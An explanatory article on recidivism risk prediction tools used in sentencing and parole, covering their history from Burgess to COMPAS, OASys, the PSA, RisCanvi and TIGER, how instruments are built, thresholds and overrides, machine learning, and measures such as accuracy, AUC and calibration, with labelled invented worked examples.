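# Risk Prediction Tools in Sentencing and Parole: Accuracy, Base Rates and Who Decides

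## What are parole and sentencing prediction tools?

Parole and sentencing prediction tools are scoring procedures that estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again. Probation officers and prison staff fill them in, and judges, parole boards and supervising officers read the results. Most add up points for recorded facts, such as past convictions, age at first arrest and employment, and compare the total with the outcomes of earlier people who had similar totals. The practice began in Illinois about a century ago and is now common in the United States. According to *The Future of Parole in America* (2017), a majority of paroling authorities had adopted guidelines, decision instruments or risk assessment tools for granting or denying parole. England and Wales have their own national system. People disagree about how much a score reveals about one person, and about who really decides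 once officials have the score.

### One file, several scores

When a man is convicted of a felony in Michigan, an agent of the state's corrections department interviews him before sentencing and writes a report for the judge on his record and circumstances. As part of the interview, the agent completes COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial software package. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), a manual for judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, defines risk as the likelihood of an arrest for a violent or a non-violent felony within three years. Separate "needs" scales cover matters such as substance abuse and are meant to guide treatment and supervision. In a pilot in Kalamazoo County, agents added COMPAS information, mainly on needs, to almost 350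 reports in about a year. The two judges wrote that it had not changed their sentences but had helped them fit probation conditions to the individual. This is the judges' own account, relayed by the department that was introducing the tool.

If the man goes to prison, staff assess him again at intake to choose an institution or unit for him. Staff once relied on experience and training alone. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), actuarial tools, which are based on the recorded outcomes of past groups, came into use in the 1970s. The intake assessment is meant to predict misconduct in prison. A man who is unlikely to cause trouble there may still be likely to reoffend after release, or the reverse.

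Some years later he becomes eligible for parole. Staff then complete COMPAS Reentry, a version for prisoners who may be returning to the community, and the parole board can use the results to decide on release and set conditions. The board also has a parole guidelines score, for which a field agent enters the data under an older Michigan Department of Corrections policy. The Office of Legislative Corrections Ombudsman's *Parole Process* (2014) explains to prisoners that the score falls into a range indicating a low, average or high probability of parole. A high score therefore favors the prisoner, unlike a high score on COMPAS. The high range begins at +3, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals (2017).

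In England and Wales, the same form, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), is used at several stages from sentencing to parole. The National Offender Management Service's blank copy, *OASys (Offender Assessment System) Full assessment* (2011), lists a pre-sentence report, the start of custody, pre-release, recall and parole among the purposes of an assessment. The Probation Service writes the pre-sentence report to help the court find the most suitable way of dealing with the offender, according to Robinson and Wolcke (2025), in *Pre-Sentence Reports*. In the official *Flow chart for case allocation* (2025), the probation team at court produces a score for the risk of serious recidivism where it can, along with a risk screening, and the officer responsible for the case completes a full OASys assessment after sentence. For a prisoner with a fixed sentence of more than ten months, the full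 assessment is due within ten weeks of sentencing, according to the Prison Reform Trust's *Offender Management and sentence planning*.

### The vocabulary, with a hundred people

An *instrument* is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a number, the *risk score*. *Thresholds* are cut-off scores that divide people into *risk bands* such as low, moderate and high. *Recidivism* is whatever event counts as failure within a stated period, such as a new arrest within three years. If police arrest 30 of a group of 100 people within three years of their release from prison, the *base rate* is 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, though the rate is close to some real ones. The base rate describes the whole group and does not depend on anyone's risk score.

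Suppose also that 40 people score above the high-risk threshold, and that 20 of them are among the 30 people police later arrest.

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Other bands | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 20 people in the high band who had no new arrest are *false positives*. The false positive rate is their share of everyone who had no new arrest, which is 20 out of 70, or about 29 per cent. The 10 people outside the high band who did have a new arrest are *false negatives*, and the false negative rate is 10 out of 30, or about 33 per cent. A separate figure, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of the high band who had a new arrest, which is 20 out of 40. A defendant in the high band would probably want to know this figure, since it means that half the people in that band had no new arrest.

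Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a lower cut-off puts 55 people in the high band, including 25 of the 30 reoffenders, the false negative rate drops to 17 per cent, but false positives rise to 30 and their rate to 43 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment and judicial decisions, call the choice of threshold a normative matter rather than an empirical one. Data can show how many people fall on each side of a cut-off, but not how many of them it is right to hold to prevent one more offence.

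The definition of recidivism needs as much care as the threshold. COMPAS in Michigan counts felony arrests over three years. In the early 1970s, the American federal parole board counted new convictions with a sentence of sixty days or more, outstanding warrants for absconding, and returns to prison for technical violations (breaches of parole rules without a new conviction) over two years. A parolee sent back to prison only for missing appointments would count as a recidivist under the federal definition but not under Michigan's.

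### From Burgess to COMPAS

The first prediction table in official use came out of a parole scandal in Illinois. In 1926 escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden, and police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that the governor appointed a commission of outside experts, and that Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, contributed to its work.

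Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons, and sorted them by 21 factors. A man received one point for each factor on which men in his category had violated parole less often than average. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints the original 1928 table, which covers 1,000 men. The base rate works out at about 28.5 per cent. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, 1.5 per cent violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of the 25 men with four or fewer. These two groups contained only 93 of the 1,000 men. The largest group, 287 men with seven to nine points, had a violation rate of 44 per cent, close to half.

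Illinois began using the method in 1933 and was the only state to do so until the 1960s. The factors included race or nationality and a "social type" such as hobo, gangster or ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox trace the tool to eugenic criminology, the belief that most crime comes from a class of people who are born inferior, but they grant that these origins alone are not enough reason to reject what courts use today. Schuessler objected that 22 published tables reduced error by only 16 per cent on average, compared with making the same prediction for everyone based on the overall rate.

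In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions made by formulas with those made by trained professionals. He gathered about twenty studies, including Burgess's, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the professionals or better. In *Parole Decision-Making* (1974), Hoffman and Beck reported on a new instrument for the United States Board of Parole. One reason they gave for adopting it was that actuarial methods had proven more effective than clinical ones.

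Hoffman and Beck's instrument was the Salient Factor Score, and the parole board's successor, the US Parole Commission, kept the approach. The score had nine items and ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores indicating better prospects. Hoffman and Beck tested it on 1,581 released prisoners whose cases had not been used to build it. Over two years, 91 per cent of those in the "very good" band had a favourable outcome, as did a majority, 55 per cent, of those in the "poor" band.

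The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* divides risk assessment into four generations. The first was unaided professional judgement. The second consists of tools like those of Burgess and Hoffman, which rely on *static factors* such as past convictions. The third added *dynamic factors*, such as drug use or attitudes, which a person can change, so that staff could aim treatment at them. The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), a third-generation tool from the 1990s, is among the most widely used instruments in the world for sentencing and probation, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Fourth-generation tools link the assessment to a plan for managing the case. They include COMPAS, now best known for a dispute over whether its errors fall more heavily on Black defendants. OASys, which the prison and probation services of England and Wales piloted from 1999,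 serves much the same purpose as COMPAS.

The generations are less distinct than the scheme suggests. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections, most of the indicators of future risk in COMPAS are still static. Few of these tools are artificial intelligence in the current sense of the term. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working tool in the field built with advanced machine learning, a decision aid at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole that combines many decision trees. Most of the others are recognisably derived from Burgess's points system.

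### What a score can do in law

The same risk score can have very different legal weight. At its weakest, the judge or parole board considers it along with everything else and is free to disregard it. The Indiana Supreme Court gave scores this role at sentencing in *Malenchik v. Indiana* (2010). Judges could use an assessment as a supplement when deciding how a defendant should serve a sentence, but could not treat the score itself as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

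A score can also create a presumption, an expected outcome that the decision-maker must justify departing from. The federal board did this in 1973 with a grid that set the four bands of the Salient Factor Score against six categories of offence severity. Each cell showed the customary range of time to serve before release. Examiners who wanted to go outside the range had to explain why and get an additional examiner's approval. They could also reject a score as substantially inaccurate and substitute their own judgement, with written reasons. Hoffman and Beck call this a clinical override, and *override* is now the general word for a human decision that departs from a score or from the recommendation attached to it.

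Michigan now has a stricter version for parole. The Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953*, as amended in 2018, allows the parole board to refuse a prisoner whose score indicates a "high probability" of parole only if it gives, in writing, substantial and compelling objective reasons from a list of eleven. The list is fairly broad and includes threats of harm, refusal of required programmes, being a suspect in an unsolved case under active investigation, and a psychological evaluation from the past three years that indicates high risk. The restriction covers offences committed on or after 12 December 2018 and excludes life sentences. The score is broader than a risk prediction, because the parole guidelines must take account of the offence, prison conduct and programme performance, and may also use statistical risk screening.

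If a score is binding, nobody has the authority to override it. Louisiana, for example, bars prisoners from parole unless a tool called TIGER rates them low risk.

A score's legal force can differ from its influence in practice. A parole board may routinely override a presumption, and a judge may follow an advisory score every time. *Displacement* occurs when the score determines the outcome while a person remains formally responsible for it. Both advisory and binding scores can produce it.

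### Bail is a different decision

Much of the research on how officials respond to scores comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. The usual example of a bail tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors. The defendant has not been convicted, and the judge wants to know whether he will return to court and whether he will be arrested before then, often a period of months. A sentencing judge is also choosing a punishment, so retribution and deterrence count, and a low score may properly make little difference after a serious crime. A parole board decides after the sentence has been set and can consider the person's behaviour in custody.

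Researchers have good reason to study bail, because courts hold many bail hearings and the outcomes arrive quickly. Findings about whether judges look at a risk score, and when they depart from it, are plausibly relevant to sentencing and parole, where other officials see similar scores. Error rates and effects on detention transfer much less well, because the people being assessed, the base rates and the aims of the decision are all different.

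### The case for the tools, and the worry

Supporters expect prediction tools to make decisions more consistent, since two people with the same record receive the same score whichever official is on duty. They also expect fewer low-risk people in prison, because officials who can identify them have a reason to choose probation or earlier release. The Michigan Department of Corrections cites an Ohio study of 13,676 offenders, in which residential programmes lowered recidivism among people at moderate to high risk but raised it among those at low risk.

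Officials may stop deciding for themselves and accept a score even when other information in front of them should change the outcome, a tendency known as *automation bias*. A signature on the order does not show whether anyone considered the rest of the file.

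## How is a risk instrument built?

Developers start with the records of people whose later conduct is known and look for facts, available when the decision was made, that were associated with reoffending. Some steps are statistical, because data can show which answer is better. Others are policy choices, including how to define failure at the start and what rules to set for using the score at the end.

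### The people and the outcome

The past population should resemble the people the instrument will score. For the PSA, a bail tool with nine factors, the developers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp had 1.5 million cases from 2001 to 2011, drawn from nearly 300 American jurisdictions. They used only about 750,000, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). They left out incomplete records and defendants who stayed in jail, who could not miss a hearing or be arrested in the community.

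Other instruments are built on data from far fewer people. Prisons in Catalonia have used one called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested alternatives to it using data on 17,542 releases. They report that their dataset is 17 times the size of the one used to build the current version, which implies about a thousand cases.

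Developers then decide what counts as failure and how long to track people after release. This is a policy choice, but it also affects the quality of the data. RisCanvi counts a person as a recidivist if, within five years of release, he receives a new prison sentence and enters prison to serve it. Because courts are slow, a man who returns to prison may be serving time for something he did before his first term, and someone has to apply complex legal rules to separate such cases from new offences. Arrests are easier to count, but they are a flawed measure of crime.

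A long window also makes the data old. Singh and Castillo could confirm who had stayed out of prison only among people released up to 2014. For releases from 2015 to 2018, they added the known recidivists but not the non-recidivists. As a result, recidivists made up about 55 per cent of their training data but 29 per cent of the people released in 2019, on whom they tested their models. Without a correction, probabilities fitted to such data would be too high, though their models predict only yes or no.

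### Predictors and weights

The next step is mostly statistical. VanNostrand and Lowenkamp had hundreds of candidate factors, including drug use, mental health, family situation and employment. Factors that staff could learn only by interviewing the defendant did not improve the predictions, so the developers dropped them. The nine that remain come from the current case and the criminal record. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the organisation Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists them:

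- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- a pending charge at the time of the arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in court in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

Choosing which facts to include is partly a policy decision, because a fact can predict reoffending and still be one that a court should not hold against anybody. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), a statement by the tool's funder, says that the tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography.

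Burgess gave every factor the same weight, one point. Most developers now estimate the weights, usually by logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the predicted probabilities best fit the recorded outcomes. They should then test the instrument on people whose records they did not use, because the weights can fit chance patterns in one dataset.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three yes-or-no facts about people leaving prison: whether they are under 25 (A), whether they have three or more past convictions (C), and whether they have no job arranged (J). Each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The outcome is a new arrest within three years. All the numbers are invented. The regression gives this formula:

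log-odds = −1.9 + 0.7A + 1.1C + 0.4J

The odds are the probability of an arrest divided by the probability of no arrest, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The developer converts log-odds back to a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). For a 22-year-old man with four convictions and a job waiting, the log-odds are −1.9 + 0.7 + 1.1 = −0.1, which converts to a probability of 47.5 per cent.

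Few officials want to work with logarithms, so the developer converts the weights into points. Dividing each weight by the smallest, 0.4, gives 1.75, 2.75 and 1, which round to 2, 3 and 1. The man has five of a possible six points. Each point stands for 0.4 on the log-odds scale, so his five points convert back to −1.9 + 2.0 = 0.1, or a risk of 52.5 per cent. Rounding alone has raised his estimated risk by five percentage points.

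| Points | Probability of a new arrest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 52.5% |
| 6 | 62% |

The PSA's developers instead rounded the odds ratio, the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. In the example, the ratios are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.49, which round to the same points as before, 2, 3 and 1. The two methods agree here only because the weights are small. A factor with a weight of 2.2, twice that of the convictions, would have an odds ratio of 9 and earn nine points, whereas dividing the weight by 0.4 gives 5.5.

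Lowenkamp rounded for easier scoring and wider applicability. Ease of scoring matters much less now, because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits calculating the scores by hand, to avoid human error.

The PSA produces separate scores for failure to appear, new arrest and new violent arrest. *PSA Scoring Grids*, a local version published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists the points for each factor. On the new-arrest scale, a pending charge adds three points, the most of any factor. A 22-year-old defendant with a pending charge and one past misdemeanour conviction gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points out of 13. A table then converts the points to a score from 1 to 6. In the data used to build the scale, the rates of new arrest at the six scores were 10, 15, 23, 30, 48 and 55 per cent, according to Stanford Law School. The rate rises with each score, but unevenly, by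 five percentage points from 1 to 2 and by 18 from 4 to 5.

Singh and Castillo's results suggest that the weights do not measure how much each fact contributes to crime. They produced 78 scoring systems with similar accuracy but quite different weights, and two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for a person 91 per cent of the time. Many predictors overlap, so one can replace another.

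### Thresholds, names and overrides

The developer in the example might call 0 to 2 points low risk, 3 to 4 moderate and 5 to 6 high. The 22-year-old man would then be rated high risk. If the developer had kept the unrounded formula and set the cutoff for high risk at 50 per cent, the man would have fallen just below it.

RisCanvi illustrates how much the choice of cut-off affects the errors an instrument makes. Among people released in 2019, the version in use missed 84.3 per cent of recidivists and wrongly flagged 5.2 per cent of non-recidivists. Singh and Castillo's points system missed only 17.0 per cent of recidivists but wrongly flagged 43.0 per cent of non-recidivists. They conclude that their system performs much better because its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of recidivists and non-recidivists classified correctly) is 70.0 per cent, against 55.3 for the old version.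 Some of this gain may come from a lower cut-off rather than better weights. The old version has the higher plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, at 71.5 per cent against 64.6. A prison service that cared mainly about not holding people unnecessarily could reasonably prefer the old cut-off.

Instrument design can also involve naming levels of risk. The PSA reports numbers, but Kentucky requires risk levels, and Lowenkamp designed a set for the state. A label such as "high" does not correspond to a fixed probability. In the PSA's development data, 55 per cent of people with the top score for new arrest were arrested again, while 11.1 per cent of those with the top score for violence were arrested for a violent offence.

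The last step is to decide what officials should do with a score and when they may depart from it. Places that adopt the PSA must first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, and APPR says that the tool does not replace the judge's discretion. The federal parole board's override rules of the 1970s were more demanding. Both kinds of rule are entirely policy choices, and a developer could change either without changing any of the instrument's weights.

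### Interviews, trade secrets and forests

The PSA is among the simplest modern instruments, and its factors and weights are public. The LSI-R, an older tool common in sentencing and probation, takes more work to complete. An assessor interviews the offender and scores 54 items, covering areas such as companions, finances, alcohol and attitudes. Its developers drew on decades of clinical psychology and criminology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place it in a tradition where researchers base the form of the calculation on theory or earlier research instead of leaving it to a fitting procedure. The interview identifies problems that staff can address in treatment. However, two assessors may score the same offender differently, which is less of a problem when every item comes from a court record.

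COMPAS is harder to describe because its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, call it an undisclosed machine learning model that uses hundreds of characteristics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it, which suggest that it is close to a linear model, in which each fact adds a fixed amount to the score. These reconstructions are better evidence of how COMPAS works than its reputation is, but they are of limited use to a defendant, who still cannot check the weights that produced his score.

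The one clear exception to points systems is the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which the statistician and criminologist Richard Berk has described. A forest consists of many decision trees. To grow one tree, a computer takes a random sample of past cases and splits it by the question, such as "under 25?", that best separates reoffenders from the rest. It then splits the resulting groups again and again, considering a random selection of predictors for each split. Each tree places a new person in the group that matches him and votes for the more common outcome in that group. Unlike a simple points system, a forest can allow for combinations of predictors. For example, three past convictions might matter a great deal at 22 but hardly at all at 60.

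Berk's forest also takes into account how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board thinks releasing a man who reoffends is four times as bad as holding one who would not have. The developer can count each past reoffender four times, or sample reoffenders more heavily to the same effect. This lowers the cut-off for predicting reoffending from 50 per cent of a group to 20 per cent. In a group of ten past prisoners, two reoffenders now count as eight, which equals the eight who did not reoffend. With three reoffenders the count is twelve against seven, so the tree predicts reoffending even though most of the group did not reoffend.

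If a false negative is considered R times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + R), so a ratio of ten to one puts it at about 9 per cent. Anyone can adjust the threshold of a points system in this way after it is built. In a random forest, the ratio also affects how the trees split the data, so officials have to choose it before fitting starts. This usefully makes them state a value judgement that a label like "high risk" tends to hide.

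### Why machine learning has added little

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether random forests and similar methods predict better than a list of points. They suggest, plausibly, that machine learning gains most on images, sound and text, where many inputs combine in complicated ways. A criminal justice file usually contains age, past offences, pending charges, employment and a few other facts, and their relation to risk is mostly simple. Risk rises with the number of convictions and falls with age, and adding up points captures much of that.

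Singh and Castillo's comparison fits this explanation. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On the 2019 releases, CatBoost reached a balanced accuracy of 70.7 per cent, against 70.0 for the system of whole-number points. Both used the same 43 facts, and the developers constrained both so that progress in rehabilitation could not raise a prisoner's risk score. Switching to CatBoost would have improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the prison service would have lost a score that staff can add up and explain.

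*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine predictions, used a small logistic regression for the COMPAS data because models with only a few features had already performed well on it.

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes one exception, a project to identify the 100 people most likely to return to jail within a year so that a team could offer them help. Random forests consistently predicted better than the other kinds of model the researchers tried. Among the 5 per cent of people with the highest scores, 46 per cent had a new jail booking, compared with 2 per cent among the 5 per cent with the lowest scores. But the project needed only the top of the ranking to be accurate, and a mistake meant an unnecessary offer of help. A parole board, by contrast, needs a usable estimate for everyone who comes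 before it.

### The forecasting challenge

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held the largest public contest in recidivism forecasting, offering prizes for forecasts about parolees. The institute reports that just over 70 teams took part. They used records of more than 25,000 people released to parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Teams received the outcomes for a random 70 per cent of the people and forecast them for the remaining 30 per cent. Recidivism meant an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanour. The teams first estimated each person's probability of arrest in the first year. The organisers then removed those who had been arrested, and the teams made new forecasts for the second year, and later for the third.

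The organisers scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an arrest as 1 and no arrest as 0. Lower scores are better. A 30 per cent forecast has a squared difference of 0.49 if police arrest the person and 0.09 if they do not. Forecasting 50 per cent for everybody scores 0.25, which is easy to beat. A more serious comparison is to forecast, for each person, the average arrest rate for people of the same race, sex or age group, or some combination of these. The results for men were as follows.

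| Year | 50% for everyone | Best demographic average | Best winning entry | Reduction in error from the demographic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 17.3% |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 9.5% |

The best Brier scores for women were 0.154, 0.120 and 0.114, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results*. Women did not necessarily behave more predictably than men, because police arrested fewer of them and the Brier score tends to fall as an outcome becomes rarer.

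For the first year, teams had prison records, detailed criminal histories and any outside data they chose to add, and the best of them reduced the error for men by about a tenth compared with a table of averages. The second-year results look better, but they may overstate how well the forecasts would work in practice. From that round on, the teams also had information about each person's supervision, such as the share of days employed. These figures were averages over the three years of supervision, including time after the period the teams were forecasting. If a man lost his job because of an arrest, his employment figure would partly reflect the event the teams were trying to predict, and a parole officer would not have that information in advance.

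White, Rief and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, acknowledge a possible leak of this kind, which they attribute to patterns of data entry. They read 25 of the winners' reports. Seventeen teams used decision trees, ten used neural networks and seven used regression, and many combined methods. In the first year, teams most often ranked age at release, gang affiliation and past felony arrests among their top five predictors. Employment became more prominent later, when employment data were available.

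The synthesis concludes that simpler models performed practically as well as complex ones and recommends that agencies favour transparent methods. That is probably right, but the contest supports it less firmly than the wording suggests. For men in the second year, the best winning score was 8.5 per cent lower than the weakest winning score, a nontrivial gap. The organisers compared winners with one another and with demographic averages, but not with a points instrument already in use, so the contest does not show how much an agency would gain by replacing one.

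The organisers also gave prizes for fairness, which show how a rule set in advance can shape a model. They reduced a team's score according to the difference between the false positive rates of Black and white parolees, counting any forecast above 50 per cent as a prediction of arrest. The demographic averages never went above 50 per cent, so they produced no false positives and no penalty. In *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, Wheeler (2021) wrote that his team, which won several prizes, had deliberately biased its predictions to meet the racial fairness constraint.

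### Language models

One way to improve machine learning predictions can be to add data that a standard file lacks. Nath and colleagues used messages from therapeutic communities, which are locked low-security facilities in the American Midwest where residents with histories of crime and substance abuse send each other short notes of praise or correction. A language model called BERT converted about 206,000 notes from 982 women and 1,649 men into numbers, which the researchers used to predict a return to prison within three years. With only the facts known at entry, the AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender) was barely above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. With the notes, it rose to between 0.70 and 0.72.

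The improvement is large because the starting point was so low. Nath and colleagues describe the final figure as comparable to, or slightly better than, published results for COMPAS, which does not need such messages. The messages seem to contain real information about the people who wrote them. But few prisons collect anything similar, and residents might write differently if they knew their messages would be used to calculate a risk score.

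*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model, using what it had already learned about crime, could improve on predictions from an ordinary case file. In data about defendants assigned to different judges, the model's forecasts explained none of the variation in recidivism that the existing facts had left unexplained. Those facts, even criminal history, were poor predictors in this dataset, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

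## What does an accuracy figure say?

The simplest measure of an instrument is the percentage of its predictions that are correct. To calculate it, a researcher chooses a threshold, predicts that everyone above it will reoffend and everyone below it will not, and compares these predictions with what happened. The percentage means little unless we also know how often a person without the instrument would have been right.

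### Percentage correct

Louisiana's parole board once used a 13-question tool called LARNA (Louisiana Risk Needs Assessment). It was 62 per cent accurate, according to *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article by Louisiana State University (LSU) about its own work for the state's prisons. Ed Shihadeh, an LSU sociologist who helped to develop LARNA's replacement, TIGER, called that figure "about a coin flip". LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 per cent or more.

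A coin toss is too low a standard for judging the tool. LSU also reports that the share of parolees who return to prison within five years fell from 47 to 42 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about individual parolees and predicted that none would return would have been right 53 per cent of the time at the earlier rate and 58 per cent at the later one. If LARNA's 62 per cent figure refers to this outcome, the tool did between four and nine percentage points better than that blanket prediction. The blanket prediction became five points more accurate only because fewer people returned to prison.

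However, LSU does not say which outcome either accuracy figure refers to, and the omission matters most for TIGER. If 42 per cent of parolees return and TIGER is right about 80 per cent of them, it is a very good instrument. But if the outcome happens to only 20 per cent of people, predicting that it will happen to nobody is also right 80 per cent of the time. LSU also does not say which TIGER model reaches 80 per cent. The American Civil Liberties Union's *TIGER Algorithmic Audit* lists separate models for supervision risk, institutional risk and other purposes. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have the moderate or high ratings that now rule out parole, although some of them would not be eligible anyway.

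Shihadeh also wrongly inferred from LARNA's 62 per cent accuracy that every prisoner had roughly an even chance of committing another crime. A tool that is right 62 per cent of the time can still correctly put one prisoner's risk at 10 per cent and another's at 80. His better complaint was that LARNA rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk, which gave the board little useful information. TIGER places most of them towards the low end. But that is an improvement only if people with higher risk ratings return to prison more often, and LSU does not report how many people at each rating returned.

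The benchmark for accuracy depends on how recidivism is defined, even for the same people. *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (Desmarais and Singh, 2013) reports that within three years of release from jail or prison in the United States, two-thirds of people are rearrested and half are reincarcerated for a new crime or a parole violation. Guessing that everyone will be rearrested is therefore right 67 per cent of the time, while guessing that everyone will be reincarcerated is right half the time. In a study described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, COMPAS was about 65 per cent accurate for defendants in Broward County, Florida. That accuracy would be slightly worse than guessing the same outcome for everyone when two-thirds of people share the outcome, and 15 percentage points better when half do.

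An instrument can also be useful without beating the benchmark. In the same invented group of 100 people, police arrest 30. The instrument is right about 20 of the 40 people in its high band and 50 of the 60 in the other bands, so it is 70 per cent accurate. Predicting no arrests at all is also 70 per cent accurate. Yet the instrument separates a group in which police arrest half the people from a group in which they arrest one in six, and a parole board could use that information.

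The version of RisCanvi in use in Catalan prisons was hardly more accurate than predicting that nobody released in 2019 would reoffend, which was right about 71 per cent of the time. The points system that Singh and Castillo proposed was much less accurate than that prediction, even though it missed far fewer reoffenders than the version in use. Percentage correct gives equal weight to missing a reoffender and wrongly flagging someone. When most people do not reoffend, the easiest way to raise it is to flag almost nobody. In an extreme case given by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95 per cent accurate.

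### Comparing pairs of people

Most researchers report the area under the curve (AUC) because it does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of reoffenders who score above each possible threshold against the share of non-reoffenders who do. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie counting as half.

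Suppose three people who reoffended had scores of 8, 6 and 3, and four who did not had scores of 7, 4, 3 and 1. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives twelve pairs. In the table, a pair counts as 1 if the reoffender scored higher, 0 if the non-reoffender did, and ½ if they tied.

| | Non-reoffender with 7 | Non-reoffender with 4 | Non-reoffender with 3 | Non-reoffender with 1 | Total |
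|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffender with 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Reoffender with 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reoffender with 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ |

The total is 8.5 out of 12, so the AUC is 0.71. Guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. The same method works for risk bands, though bands produce many more ties. For the group of 100 people above, the AUC is 0.69.

An AUC of 0.71 means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the instrument would pick out the reoffender 71 per cent of the time, not that 71 per cent of its predictions are correct. A parole board never faces that task, because it sees one prisoner at a time and does not know whether he will reoffend.

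The AUC also averages performance over every possible cut-off, including many that no agency would adopt, while officials act on a particular one. Two instruments with the same AUC can produce quite different errors at the cut-off in use, because one may identify the few most dangerous people well and the other the safest.

The AUC also does not depend directly on the base rate. Suppose the example had 40 non-reoffenders instead of four, with ten at each of the original scores. The reoffenders would win 85 of 120 comparisons, so the AUC would still be 0.71. But the base rate would drop from 43 per cent to 7 per cent, and people who scored 6 or more would be much less likely to reoffend. Two of the three people with such scores reoffended in the original group, compared with two of twelve in the larger group.

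The AUC does depend on who is in the sample. If the researcher adds ten frail old prisoners to the original seven, all with a score of 0 and none of whom reoffends, each of the three reoffenders wins ten more comparisons. The AUC rises to 38.5 out of 42, or 0.92, although the instrument is no better at telling the original seven apart. Real prison populations contain groups rather like this. Keith Nordyke, who developed TIGER with Shihadeh, told LSU that not one second-degree murderer in 15 years of Louisiana release data had come back to prison. Including many such people in a test would make an instrument look better without helping a board with its difficult cases.

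Finally, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how large anyone's risk is. If a developer relabelled the scores of 8, 6 and 3 as risks of 80, 60 and 30 per cent, or as 8, 6 and 3 per cent, and did the same with everyone else's scores, the AUC would not change, though a judge would probably treat an 80 per cent risk very differently from an 8 per cent one.

### Calibration

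*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates later observed. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 10 per cent reoffend, and about 60 in every 100 with a predicted risk of 60 per cent. An instrument can have a good AUC and still be badly calibrated, as in the following invented results for 400 people.

| Predicted risk | People | Reoffended | Observed rate |
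|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 40% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Comparing each of the 100 reoffenders with each of the 300 non-reoffenders gives an AUC of 0.75, which is better than most published results for real instruments. The groups are in the right order, but the predictions add up to 200 reoffenders, twice as many as there were. A parole board that refused anyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent would refuse everyone in the bottom two rows of the table, including 100 people whose real risk was 30 per cent.

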